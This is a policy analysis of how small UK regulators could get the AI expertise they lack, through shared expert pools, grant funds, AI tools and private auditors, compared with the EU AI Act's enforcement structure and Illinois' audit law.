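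The independent evidence is limited. The evaluation of the Hub relied on interviews, documents and feedback from participants, who said they felt more confident and had saved time and money. One applicant said that without the Hub it would have launched in the UK without knowing the rules. These accounts suggest that the advice was useful to those who received it, but nobody measured whether their products were safer or complied better with the law. The evaluation also did not cover the rest of the forum's work.

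In *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, Schlesinger and Kretschmer studied the forum through detailed interviews and contact with its staff. They call it a notable innovation that shows public agencies can cross boundaries and pool their knowledge. That finding is about how the regulators work together and doesn't settle whether consumers are better protected as a result. There appears to be no independent evaluation of the whole forum that compares its costs with its effects or examines what regulators outside it have gained.

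## Can regulators share experts, testing facilities and funds?

A coordination forum lets regulators share what they know, but each member still has to supply its own staff, and some will never have enough specialists. Five specialists would cost the Legal Services Board close to 9% of its budget. Regulators could instead share a pool of specialists or a testing facility, or apply for grants from a central fund. Britain has mostly chosen grants. The European Union has set up a pool of experts and promised a testing facility.

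### The Turing Institute's proposed hub

After its interviews with regulators, The Alan Turing Institute proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub in 2022. The hub would have eight functions:

- bring regulators together to work on AI problems;
- keep up with how regulated firms use AI;
- map risks, look for gaps in regulation and watch for new developments;
- propose regulatory solutions;
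- build AI tools that several regulators could use;
- train regulators' staff;
- build up people and technical resources for regulators to share;
- put regulators in touch with industry and civil society.

The Turing Institute wanted a politically independent centre of excellence in AI to host the hub. The Institute fits that description rather well, which is a reason for a little caution about its recommendation. Still, a neutral host has advantages, because a small regulator may not want to show its weaknesses to a ministry or a larger regulator.

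Membership of the hub would be voluntary. The government would pay to set it up, and regulators would commit some of their own resources. The interviewees had found that existing forums covered only some of the country's regulators and lacked secure funding. But the largest regulators have the most to contribute to a voluntary hub and the least need to join it. Ofcom, with about 60 AI specialists, would probably give more help than it received. This is presumably why the Institute wanted strong incentives for regulators to take part.

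The hub does not appear to have opened, though other bodies do parts of its work. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, reports that the technology ministry has set up a Central AI Risk Function. The DRCF runs research and training, mostly for its four members, and the Regulatory Innovation Office pays for individual regulators' projects. Nobody seems to be arranging for regulators to share staff, which is what a body the size of the Legal Services Board needs most.

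### Five specialists for ten regulators

Ten small regulators could, for example, jointly employ five AI specialists, though no such scheme exists. At the same assumed cost of £100,000 each, the pool would cost £500,000 a year. Each regulator would pay £50,000 and get half a person-year of work. The £50,000 would be 0.9% of the Legal Services Board's budget and about 0.15% of Ofqual's.

For £50,000, a regulator could instead hire its own half-time specialist and get at least as many hours as the pool provides. But that person might be good at designing tests and bad at writing the software to run them. The pool gives each member access to five people's skills and depends less on any one of them.

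Members also save work if the firms they regulate use the same model. Suppose a full test of a product takes 20 person-weeks, with 12 going on work that any regulator could reuse, such as writing the test software, and eight on questions particular to the field. Four regulators working separately, each testing one product built on the same model, would need 80 person-weeks. Through the pool, they would need 44, made up of 12 for the shared work and eight for each product. General-purpose AI makes this kind of saving more likely, though the saving shrinks if the suppliers have adapted the model in very different ways.

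If each of the five specialists works 44 weeks a year, the pool has 220 person-weeks. That is enough for 11 full tests, or about one per regulator, if the specialists do nothing else. If one of them spends the year answering short questions, the other four can complete only eight or nine tests.

Requests for tests will not arrive evenly. Suppose four regulators each ask for a test in April. The pool has enough staff for two teams of two, and each test takes a team ten weeks. Two regulators get their results in June, and the other two wait until late August or September. If Ofqual is one of those waiting, and it asked for a test of software that an exam board wants to use on that summer's scripts, its results will come too late.

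Someone has to decide whose requests the shared pool handles first. Equal shares are easy to defend to the regulators that pay for the pool, but they give a regulator with a serious incident no more help than one with a routine query. Ranking requests by possible harm is more sensible, but it would usually put the railway regulator ahead of the exam regulator, because a missed track defect can kill people. A regulator whose requests never came first would soon stop paying into the pool.

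A reasonable compromise would guarantee each member ten person-weeks a year, using 100 of the 220, and let a committee of members allocate the rest by urgency. Central funding would end disputes over what each member has paid for, but it would give the funder influence over which work comes first. For example, a ministry that wants faster AI adoption might prefer the specialists to work on approvals, even when regulators would rather have them investigate complaints.

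### Someone on the inside

The pool's AI specialists would know very little about housing law. They could measure how often a law firm's assistant contradicts itself when asked about an eviction notice, but a housing lawyer would have to write the questions and mark the answers. Ofqual would similarly have to lend experienced examiners to re-mark the scripts that the software had marked. A test by the pool would therefore also take up the regulator's own staff time, which the £50,000 doesn't cover.

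The regulator also needs someone who can turn a general concern into a question specialists can test. They cannot test a question as broad as "Is this marking tool safe?", but they can test whether the tool's marks differ from a senior examiner's by more than two senior examiners' marks usually differ, and whether the difference is larger for students writing in a second language. Someone at Ofqual has to know enough to ask that, to object if the test scripts all come from one kind of school, and to tell the exam board what to change afterwards.

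Ofqual would still make the decision and might have to defend it in court. Relying on the pool's findings would be a poor defence if Ofqual couldn't explain the test.

This person would not need to be able to run the tests. If the Legal Services Board hired one for £100,000 and paid £50,000 into the pool, the total would be 2.6% of its budget, which is affordable but not cheap. A team of five would take 8.7%. A regulator that joined the pool without hiring or training anyone would pay less, but it might get a careful report that none of its staff could use. The pool's staff would probably have to spend some time helping the smallest members write their requests.

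### The European Union's 60 experts

The EU's Scientific Panel is the closest thing to a working pool of shared experts. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced that it had appointed 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Commission says most of them work in universities. They serve renewable two-year terms and must publish their interests. They may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider if that could affect their independence.

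The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how a national market surveillance authority gets help:

1. The authority sends the AI Office a request that states its purpose and explains why the help is necessary and proportionate. The request must concern the authority's market surveillance work under the AI Act.
2. The AI Office considers the request, along with the panel's available capacity and the need to give every member state access to experts. It has two weeks, which start only once it has all the information it has asked for.
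3. If the AI Office approves the request, the Commission appoints a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If the AI Office refuses, it must give reasons.

An authority with no technical staff could struggle to get access to the experts, because it must first show that it needs them.

Two weeks is shorter than the 13 to 24 weeks the DRCF's Hub took to respond in full, but it covers only the decision to help. The panel's own rules of procedure set the timetable for the work.

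The panel is also small for the number of countries it serves. With three experts on each request, its 60 experts could handle 20 requests at once, fewer than one for each of the 27 member states, and only if they did no other panel work. They have other jobs, and the panel also advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves. A small national authority with a question about exam marking would find it hard to compete with these topics for the experts' time.

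The Commission recruited experts in model evaluation, cyber attacks, providers' security and measuring computing power, among other subjects. The rules also allow it to appoint experts in applied sectors and fundamental rights, but the published list of subjects is mostly about models. A national authority would get good advice on models, which its staff understand least, but would have to supply the knowledge of its own field.

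Countries may have to pay for the experts' help. Article 69 of the AI Act, in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, allows fees at a rate equivalent to what the Commission pays the experts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplified the fee rules through this amendment. At an assumed €500 a day, three experts working ten days each would cost €15,000, a small fraction of a specialist's salary. The article makes the member state responsible for the fee, so each country has to decide whether a small authority pays from its own budget.

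The panel can also obtain information that national regulators often cannot. If at least a third of the members agree, a rapporteur may ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. Supporting market surveillance is one of the panel's tasks, so this route seems to be open when the request comes from a national authority. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors would see the documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority has no comparable way to get documents from a model's provider. Still, persuading the required 20 experts to support a demand about one country's legal chatbot would take some effort.

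It is too early to judge how well the panel serves small authorities. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no national requests.

### A laboratory to share

Experts also need somewhere to run tests, with computing power and access to models. *Article 84* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test AI products for the authorities and give them independent technical advice on request. The Act's recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*, describe these structures as a way to reinforce member states' capacities. No such structure appears to be operating yet, so a national authority can ask the panel how to test a product but has to find the equipment itself.

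Britain's AI Security Institute is a very well-equipped testing body. It has more than 100 researchers, has tested 30 advanced models and received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The institute tests the most advanced models and studies how to make AI safer and society more resilient to it, but the government's description of its work includes no testing service for sectoral regulators.

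The institute's findings could still help a small regulator indirectly. If its researchers found that users could easily get a model to ignore its instructions, Ofqual would have reason to ask exam boards about products built on that model. Most of the time, though, the findings would be less relevant to Ofqual's work. AI companies agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release with the most extreme risks in mind, and those do not include unfair exam marking.

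There is a decent case for giving the institute a small team that works for regulators. No small regulator could recruit as the institute does. The government built it a recruitment service modelled on top private search firms, and it has hired people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One per cent of the institute's £240 million would pay for the illustrative pool for nearly five years.

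The main objection is that the institute relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, and they might share less if the same staff collected evidence for regulators. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee already expressed concern in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) at reports that the institute was struggling to get access to unreleased models. The institute could avoid most of this problem by passing on its methods and test software and leaving the cases to a separate team.

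The AI Growth Lab, the voluntary testing programme that began with legal services, is also a kind of shared facility. The UK government's June update, the *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), schedules statutory labs for 2027, once the Regulating for Growth Bill has given ministers the power to change rules temporarily for a trial. Companies would still have to volunteer, so a lab would not help a regulator examine a chatbot already on sale.

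### Where the British money went

The government announced its £10 million for regulators in February 2024. Computing's *Government pledges more than £100m of AI funding* divided it among 90 regulatory bodies and got about £111,000 each, roughly the assumed cost of one specialist for a year. In May, the Commons committee called the sum "clearly insufficient". The committee calculated that if the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans shared the money equally, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

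The comparison with Microsoft doesn't show how much regulators needed. A fourteenth of £10 million is about £714,000, enough to pay one specialist for seven years. This is a lot of money for a small regulator, equal to an eighth of the Legal Services Board's annual budget, but it would have come only once. More usefully, the committee recommended that the next government agree further funding with the regulators and consider an industry levy, either one-off or recurring.

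The technology ministry responded that it was training regulators as part of a £100 million package, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024). Most of the package was for other things, including research hubs in healthcare and chemistry.

The money was then slow to arrive. In a 2024 written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, ministers said they were still designing a way to allocate the £10 million and expected to launch a fund that summer. A general election followed in July. In January 2025, the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* accepted a recommendation to fund regulators' AI capabilities, some of which needed urgent attention. Departments were to assess their regulators' needs before that year's Spending Review.

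The previous government promised regulators £10 million in February 2024, but the first awards were not made until September 2025, 19 months later. They totalled £2.7 million, according to the UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*. By October the total had risen to £3.6 million, under the name of the AI Capability Fund. Ministers did not mention the £10 million when they announced the awards, so it is unclear whether the new fund replaced it. If it did, regulators got a little over a third of the promised money.

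The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), which runs the fund, lists these projects:

| Recipient | Project | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | AI to analyse air accident reports, and AI assistants and simulators for drone approvals | The regulator's own work |
| Ofgem | AI tool to speed up funding for energy infrastructure | The regulator's own work |
| DRCF | Digital library of regulation | Guidance for businesses |
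| ICO | Preparation for real-world testing of AI data protection technologies | Support for companies developing products |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | Sandbox for AI in nuclear installations | Oversight of firms' AI |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit | Research on rules for off-road self-driving vehicles | Oversight of firms' AI |

The DRCF's £800,000 was 22% of the fund, but Ofqual, the Legal Services Board and the Office of Rail and Road are not on the list.

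The office wanted the awards to test how AI could make regulators more productive, and much of the money went on regulators' own use of AI. The office has also paid for AI tools to help the MHRA's experts assess medicines and for voice technology in the Care Quality Commission's inspections. Projects like these may free staff for other work, including overseeing AI.

Smaller bodies did better from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which has paid for regulatory experiments since 2018. MLex's *UK privacy, film regulators among recipients of £9m innovation funding* (2025) reported that the government promised £8.9 million to 16 projects in October 2025. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers got money for a secure data framework to speed up home buying, and the British Board of Film Classification got money for a tool that uses AI to scan videos streamed on demand. However, the fund covers every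 kind of innovation and is open to local councils as well as regulators. Other funded projects included an ICO panel on neurotechnology and a guide to sensors in social housing in Glasgow.

The two funds total £12.5 million. The June 2026 update gives a lower total of about £11.5 million because the government left out two projects, the London Fire Brigade's and Argyll and Bute Council's. That total comprises the same £3.6 million and £7.8 million from the Pioneer Fund. Both totals exceed £10 million, but only the £3.6 million came from a fund set up for regulators' AI capability. Both count grants awarded, and regulators may have spent less.

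The grants are short-term. DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 4* (2025) required projects to last six to 12 months and finish by 30 September 2026. In a UK government evaluation of an earlier round, project leaders attributed all the results they had seen to the fund, partly because it paid for staff time and let them try things that might fail. Grant recipients have good reason to praise a grant, but the point about staff time is believable for regulators that can barely spare anyone. A regulator can use the money to hire a contractor for a year, but the contractor's knowledge may leave when the grant ends. The government's June timetable shows projects from both funds ending in 2026 and lists no further round for regulators.

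Grant competitions also favour regulators that already have someone who can design a project and write the bid. A regulator with no technical staff is less likely to win a grant, though it needs the help more. A permanent pool would have less of this bias, and £3.6 million would have paid for the illustrative one for about seven years. The specialists would still need paying after that, so the committee's idea of a recurring levy suits a pool better than another round of grants. Parliament would probably have to legislate for the levy, because a small regulator has no power to charge a model developer outside its remit.

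## Can AI tools or private auditors make up for missing staff?

Small regulators can try two substitutes for in-house specialists without waiting for a shared pool. They can use AI in their own work, or ask firms to hire outside auditors and then check the auditors. The obvious objection to both is that a regulator without expertise can't tell whether the tool or the auditor is any good.

### What regulators have built

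The CMA has the clearest result so far. It has built AI agents that go through websites as a shopper would, recording each step, to look for breaches of consumer law on many sites at once. One such breach is drip pricing, where a company advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees during checkout. The DRCF (2026) reported in June that this investment had enabled the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others. The DRCF didn't publish how many sites the agents visited or how often they were wrong, so it is hard to compare them with people checking the same sites.

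The FCA ran a short pilot on "sludge", meaning design that makes it hard for customers to do things like cancel a subscription. Language models played different kinds of customer and completed many checks quickly. But they misread some webpages and needed careful instructions to give consistent results. Staff still had to check the findings.

The FCA may go further, as its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested in a draft speech in October that AI agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence while specialists still made the difficult judgments (EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*). PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) attributes this kind of work partly to bank regulators' trouble hiring.

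Smaller or simpler tools, such as the Office of Rail and Road's document-search tool, may be a better guide for a body like Ofqual. At the ICO, software opens new cases automatically and a chatbot answers questions about data protection fees, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records*. The Food Standards Agency has a model that predicts which food businesses are likely to have poor hygiene, so that councils can inspect them first. *Tech fixes for procurement problems?*, by Sanchez-Graells, explains that councils choose whether to use the model and that an officer's inspection always decides the final score. A wrong prediction could therefore delay an inspection, but it can't determine a business's score.

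### How much time do the tools save?

The DRCF gives no figures for time saved, but other parts of government have published some. The Independent Water Commission, whose review preceded the government's decision to abolish the water regulator Ofwat, used a government tool called Consult on more than 50,000 consultation responses. Greenberg reports that the tool sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all.

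The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors the tool, because it had two chances to match whenever the groups disagreed. If each response had a single label, the tool's average agreement with a single group was between about 60% and 69%. That is still higher than the agreement between the groups, and it is a good result for a first sort.

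A planning team in Cambridge used AI to cut its first analysis of consultation responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Savings on general office work are much smaller. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day with Microsoft's assistant, or about 4% of a 7.4-hour day. The same saving would equal nearly two full-time posts at the Legal Services Board and about 15 at Ofqual, roughly the number Ofqual lost last year. But the Board's saving would be spread across 44 people and would not give it an AI specialist.

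Regulators may also need the time AI tools save them just to keep up with complaints. AI makes complaints easier to write, and TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes British public bodies struggling with the extra volume.

### Which jobs can a regulator give to AI?

The tools work best when a regulator has a lot of material, knows what it is looking for, and can check what the tool finds. Suppose the Solicitors Regulation Authority wants to check 1,000 law firms' websites for missing price information, and 100 of them break the rules. A tool finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45 sites. At half an hour per site, staff can check the 135 flagged sites in about 68 hours, instead of the 500 needed to check all 1,000. The tool misses ten firms, and the regulator will learn this only if it also checks a sample of the sites that passed.

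Similar tools can sort complaints by subject, find the relevant pages in a long filing, or detect when 30 complaints about different firms describe the same fault. Detecting shared faults could be especially useful for general-purpose AI, because the same fault at several firms may be the first sign of a problem in a shared model. Coding tools can also write much of the software for a product test, so a small regulator may need fewer engineers than the five-person team assumed in the earlier calculations.

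Judging a supplier's safety evidence is much harder to hand over. If a company told Ofqual that its marking software agrees with senior examiners 95% of the time, an AI tool could summarise the company's report and note that it covers only typed scripts. The tool couldn't verify the 95% figure, because that would require new scripts and examiners to mark them. It also couldn't detect tests that the company ran but left out of the report. Ofqual would still have to decide whether 95% is good enough when the other 5% of students might miss a university place.

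### Buying tools from the companies in the supply chain

A regulator usually has to buy its AI from the same companies that supply the firms it regulates. All four DRCF members have given staff AI productivity tools, though the DRCF doesn't name the suppliers. Microsoft, which makes the assistant in the work and pensions trial, is also one of the critical suppliers that the FCA and the Bank of England now oversee. A regulator may be slower to penalise a company whose software its staff use all day. This matters less for the smallest regulators, since most have no power over the model's provider.

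Shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem for AI tools. If the Solicitors Regulation Authority used the model behind a law firm's assistant to check the assistant's advice, it might approve a wrong answer about an eviction notice because it would make the same mistake. A model from another company would be a better check, but it may have learned from much the same text. Comparing the advice with answers written by housing lawyers would be better still.

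A supplier can also change its model after the regulator has tested it. Running a model on the regulator's own computers avoids this and keeps confidential records on site, but the regulator then needs engineers to maintain it. The DRCF's members test their tools by comparing the output with reference answers and setting a pass mark. They find this useful for choosing between a local model and a more advanced one, but they also found that writing the test materials takes a long time.

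A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a tool misses faults. If a tool misses four of 50 known faults, its true miss rate could plausibly be between 3% and 19%. With 32 misses in 400, the range narrows to about 6% to 11%, but someone has to find or write the 400 examples. Small regulators could share this work, since the DRCF has offered to discuss its lessons with other regulators.

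### How outside assurance works

Private audits move most of the technical work and its cost from the regulator to the companies. A company hires an independent auditor, who tests its AI product and inspects its records against an agreed standard. The regulator reads the reports, repeats a few of the audits and acts against companies or auditors that fall short.

| Who | Job | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|
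| Regulator or standards body | Decide what to test and what counts as a pass | Knowledge of the field and enough about AI to set a meaningful test |
| Auditor | Test the product, inspect records and report | AI testing, law and some knowledge of the field |
| Audited company | Supply records and fix faults | Engineering and record-keeping |
| Regulator | Repeat some audits and penalise bad work | One or two people who can run a test, plus investigators |

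Suppose legal regulators wanted 40 AI products audited every year, and each audit took 20 person-weeks, as in the shared pool example. The audits would need about 18 specialists. If private auditors did them and the regulators repeated one in ten, the regulators would need fewer than two specialists. At £100,000 per specialist, each audit would cost about £45,000 before the auditor's profit. A high-street law firm couldn't pay that, so the software company would have to commission one audit for all its customers.

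Private audits could also extend a regulator's reach. The Solicitors Regulation Authority could tell law firms to buy only audited AI products. Software companies would then have a commercial reason to open their records to an auditor, though the provider of the underlying model might still refuse.

### Are there enough good auditors?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain, in a market worth about £1 billion, but says the quality of their services is "currently unclear". Some offer certificates of competence, but none of the issuers is accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks whether testers and certifiers are competent. Auditors have trouble finding people with the right mix of skills, and the companies they audit sometimes withhold information. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum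 report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, though the figure is too tentative to be more than a warning sign.

Accreditation would help small regulators most, because UKAS would judge the auditors for them. The government considered accreditation but put it off, partly because the services are so new and varied that general requirements would be hard to write. It also decided against certifying particular audit methods for now, because certification can be slow and expensive and could give the false impression that experts agree on the methods.

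The government chose to start by building a profession of AI auditors. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the trade body techUK, acknowledges that the profession needed to deliver credible assurance doesn't yet exist. The AI Assurance Consortium, launched in June 2026 and chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and work out what information they should receive. A certification scheme for individuals could follow. techUK leads the group that represents industry, so companies that build AI will help to write the rules for the people who audit them. These companies know the technology, but the consortium will also need members who are willing to disagree with them.

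The roadmap also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable AI, with applications due to open in spring 2026. That is about four times the £2.7 million the government announced the same day for regulators' own AI capability. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July, but the government doesn't appear to have announced any awards. The fund concentrates on eight industrial sectors, including professional services but not schools or railways. Better testing methods could eventually help every regulator, but the fund won't pay any of them to check an auditor's work.

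### The Illinois law

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory, but only for developers of the most advanced models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly independent audits from 2028 for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read documents on site and take no copies. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute has no such right.

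The audits will be of little use to a legal or exam regulator. A developer could pass every year while its chatbot gave tenants wrong advice about eviction, because the law is about catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing these risks and followed it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

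The state may also find it hard to judge the auditors. It gets the report only after the developer has removed trade secrets and other sensitive material. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The report must name the people who did the audit, explain their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest, which gives officials some details to question. But the audit provisions don't require auditors to be licensed. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee them, and Virginia is studying a similar idea.

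### Who chooses the auditor?

Illinois bans the most obvious conflicts of interest but lets each developer choose its auditor. Few companies develop models this large, so an auditor with three of them as clients would risk a third of its income by giving one a bad report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends additional safeguards, including limits on selling other services to the same company and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and client. It notes that many experts on these models own shares in the companies that make them. It would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but only require other team members to disclose theirs. A stricter rule would be safer but might leave too few people able to do the work.

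*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition among certifiers would show which approaches work. Competition could also favour the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this. Supervising several certifiers would be less work than supervising every developer, but the government would still need enough technical expertise to notice when a certifier had become too lenient.

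A regulator could remove much of the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and billing the company. The ICO's new power to require technical reports at a company's expense is a step in this direction. Ofqual has no equivalent power over software companies, but it might be able to require an approved audit before AI is used in marking and collect the fees through the exam boards.

### Can a regulator judge what it cannot do itself?

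Checking an audit is often easier than doing one. Ofqual could give an auditor marking software with faults that Ofqual already knew about, such as lower marks for students writing in a second language, and see whether the auditor found them. It could also send the same product to two auditors and ask them to explain any differences in their findings. Ofqual wouldn't have to build an AI system for either test, but it would need someone on staff who could choose realistic faults and understand the explanations. A regulator would need the same person to make good use of a shared pool.

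The Legal Services Board's enforcement action over Axiom Ince and SSB Group shows how indirect supervision can go wrong, because it came only after clients had suffered harm. If AI audits worked the same way, a regulator might first learn that an auditor was careless from the people the product had harmed. Repeating some audits every year, including audits of products with no complaints, would improve its chance of finding out sooner.

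## How does the European Union divide the work between national regulators and a lead authority?

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, national authorities oversee AI systems, while the European Commission's AI Office oversees the general-purpose models on which many of those systems run. The AI Office can make a model's provider hand over documents, which a small regulator can't do even with shared experts or private auditors. A national authority that can't finish an investigation without information about a model can ask the AI Office to get it. Ofqual and the Legal Services Board have no similar body to ask. Many EU countries were late in appointing their authorities, though, and the request procedure will be of little use before December 2027 because it covers only high-risk systems.

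### Who enforces what

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Chatbot users must be told that they are talking to AI. Most other systems face no new requirements. General-purpose models have their own rules, which are stricter for the most capable ones.

Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing, calls the split between countries and the Commission a hybrid model. Each country needs two kinds of authority:

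- a notifying authority, which approves the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale;
- a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

The Commission's powers over models took full effect on 2 August 2026. As Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the AI Office can demand documentation, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A European AI Board, with one representative from each country, helps national authorities interpret the Act consistently, but it only advises and coordinates.

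### What are "adequate" resources?

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires member states to give their authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources". The authorities must have enough permanent staff who have a deep understanding of AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks, and who know the relevant standards and laws.

One person per subject would make a team of seven. A team of five, about the size of the illustrative team for a British regulator, could probably manage if the authority's existing lawyers covered data protection and fundamental rights. The article doesn't make clear whether each authority must have all these skills or whether a country's authorities can have them collectively. Only the second reading is practical in a country with dozens of authorities.

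The article sets no minimum number of staff and no penalty for falling short. Governments have to review their authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the staff and money are adequate. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, so the next are due in August 2027, four months before most of the high-risk rules apply. The Commission passes the information to the AI Board, which may make recommendations, but nobody has to publish it. The Commission can take a government to court for breaking EU law, though it would struggle to prove that a particular budget wasn't adequate. This duty is weak, but Britain has no equivalent.

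### Are there really 2,000 authorities?

The law firm CMS bases the total in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* on lists the Commission has published. It counts another 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities. These bodies can ask a market surveillance authority for documents about a high-risk system, so an equality body with no technical staff can get a company's file without negotiating with the company.

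The figure of 208 matches the sum of CMS's numbers for the 27 countries, which range from 20 each in Belgium, Germany and Spain to one each in Hungary and Latvia.

The figure of 2,000 probably overstates how many bodies will do AI work. CMS seems to have included every authority that enforces EU product rules in 38 categories, among them textile labels, crystal glass and tobacco. The Act gives AI duties to product authorities only for a much shorter list of laws, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. CMS's examples include the Greek recycling agency, which would probably find few AI systems to investigate. Its Finnish example, a regional workplace safety inspectorate, is more plausible because protective equipment is on the Act's list.

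Most of these bodies existed long before the Act, so their number shows little about how ready they are. Each country had to name its authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. According to Marcelin, the Commission's list had only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026, the latest available count. Germany's law took effect in late July. In Denmark, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the government still hadn't appointed a national supervisor. Danes therefore had nobody to complain to about breaches of their new rights under the chatbot transparency rules, which had begun to apply four days earlier.

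With so many authorities, two of them may reach opposite conclusions about the same product. If one country restricts a system and another country or the Commission objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. CMS still expects some contradictory interpretations in the first years.

### What can a national authority demand?

The European Commission's *Article 74* lets market surveillance authorities see all the provider's documentation for a high-risk system and the data used to train, validate and test it, through remote access where appropriate. They can also carry out some inspections remotely, which saves a small authority the cost of travelling.

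An authority can see the source code only if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It must first have tried tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents and found them insufficient.

CMS thinks even this goes too far, because the code may be enormous, constantly changing and too difficult for most authorities to interpret. The objection is reasonable, but the power probably matters less for products built on general-purpose AI than for older software. The code of a hiring tool may do little more than send a CV to another company's model and display the reply. An inspector could read all of it without learning why the tool ranks one applicant above another. The inspector would learn more by testing the tool on a few thousand invented CVs, which the authority can already do.

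All of these powers apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials, explained that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. So until December 2027, national authorities are mostly limited to enforcing the bans and the transparency rules.

### The 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising some AI systems as well as models. The European Commission's *Article 75*, which shows the amended text, lists two groups:

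- systems that run on a general-purpose model, "where the model and the system are developed by the same provider" or within one corporate group;
- systems "that constitute or that are integrated into a very large online platform" or search engine, which the Commission designates under a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

The first group has four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

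- systems related to products under the listed EU product laws, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply;
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities or financial institutions (for the last, only where the system is directly connected with their financial services);
- systems used in the administration of justice.

According to the regulation's preamble, responsibility should stay national in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. The AI Office supervises only the providers of these systems and users within the same corporate group, so a national authority supervises a hospital or employer that uses a chatbot from an unrelated company.

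The amendment lets the AI Office inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and keep records, and fine them. It can also charge a company that has broken the rules for the full cost of the investigation. EU product law allows countries to give their own authorities the same right, which would help a small regulator that can't afford a long case.

The Commission estimated that the AI Office would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff for the new role, and that the member states would together need 117, or a little over four per country, to do the same work. The saving is plausible because one team can examine a chatbot once for all 27 countries, but the Commission was seeking the role for itself when it made the estimate.

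National authorities can still ask the AI Office to act on a system it supervises. They must name the company, describe the facts and explain why they suspect a breach. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it won't. The request must go through the country's single point of contact, so a country that hasn't appointed one can't easily use the procedure.

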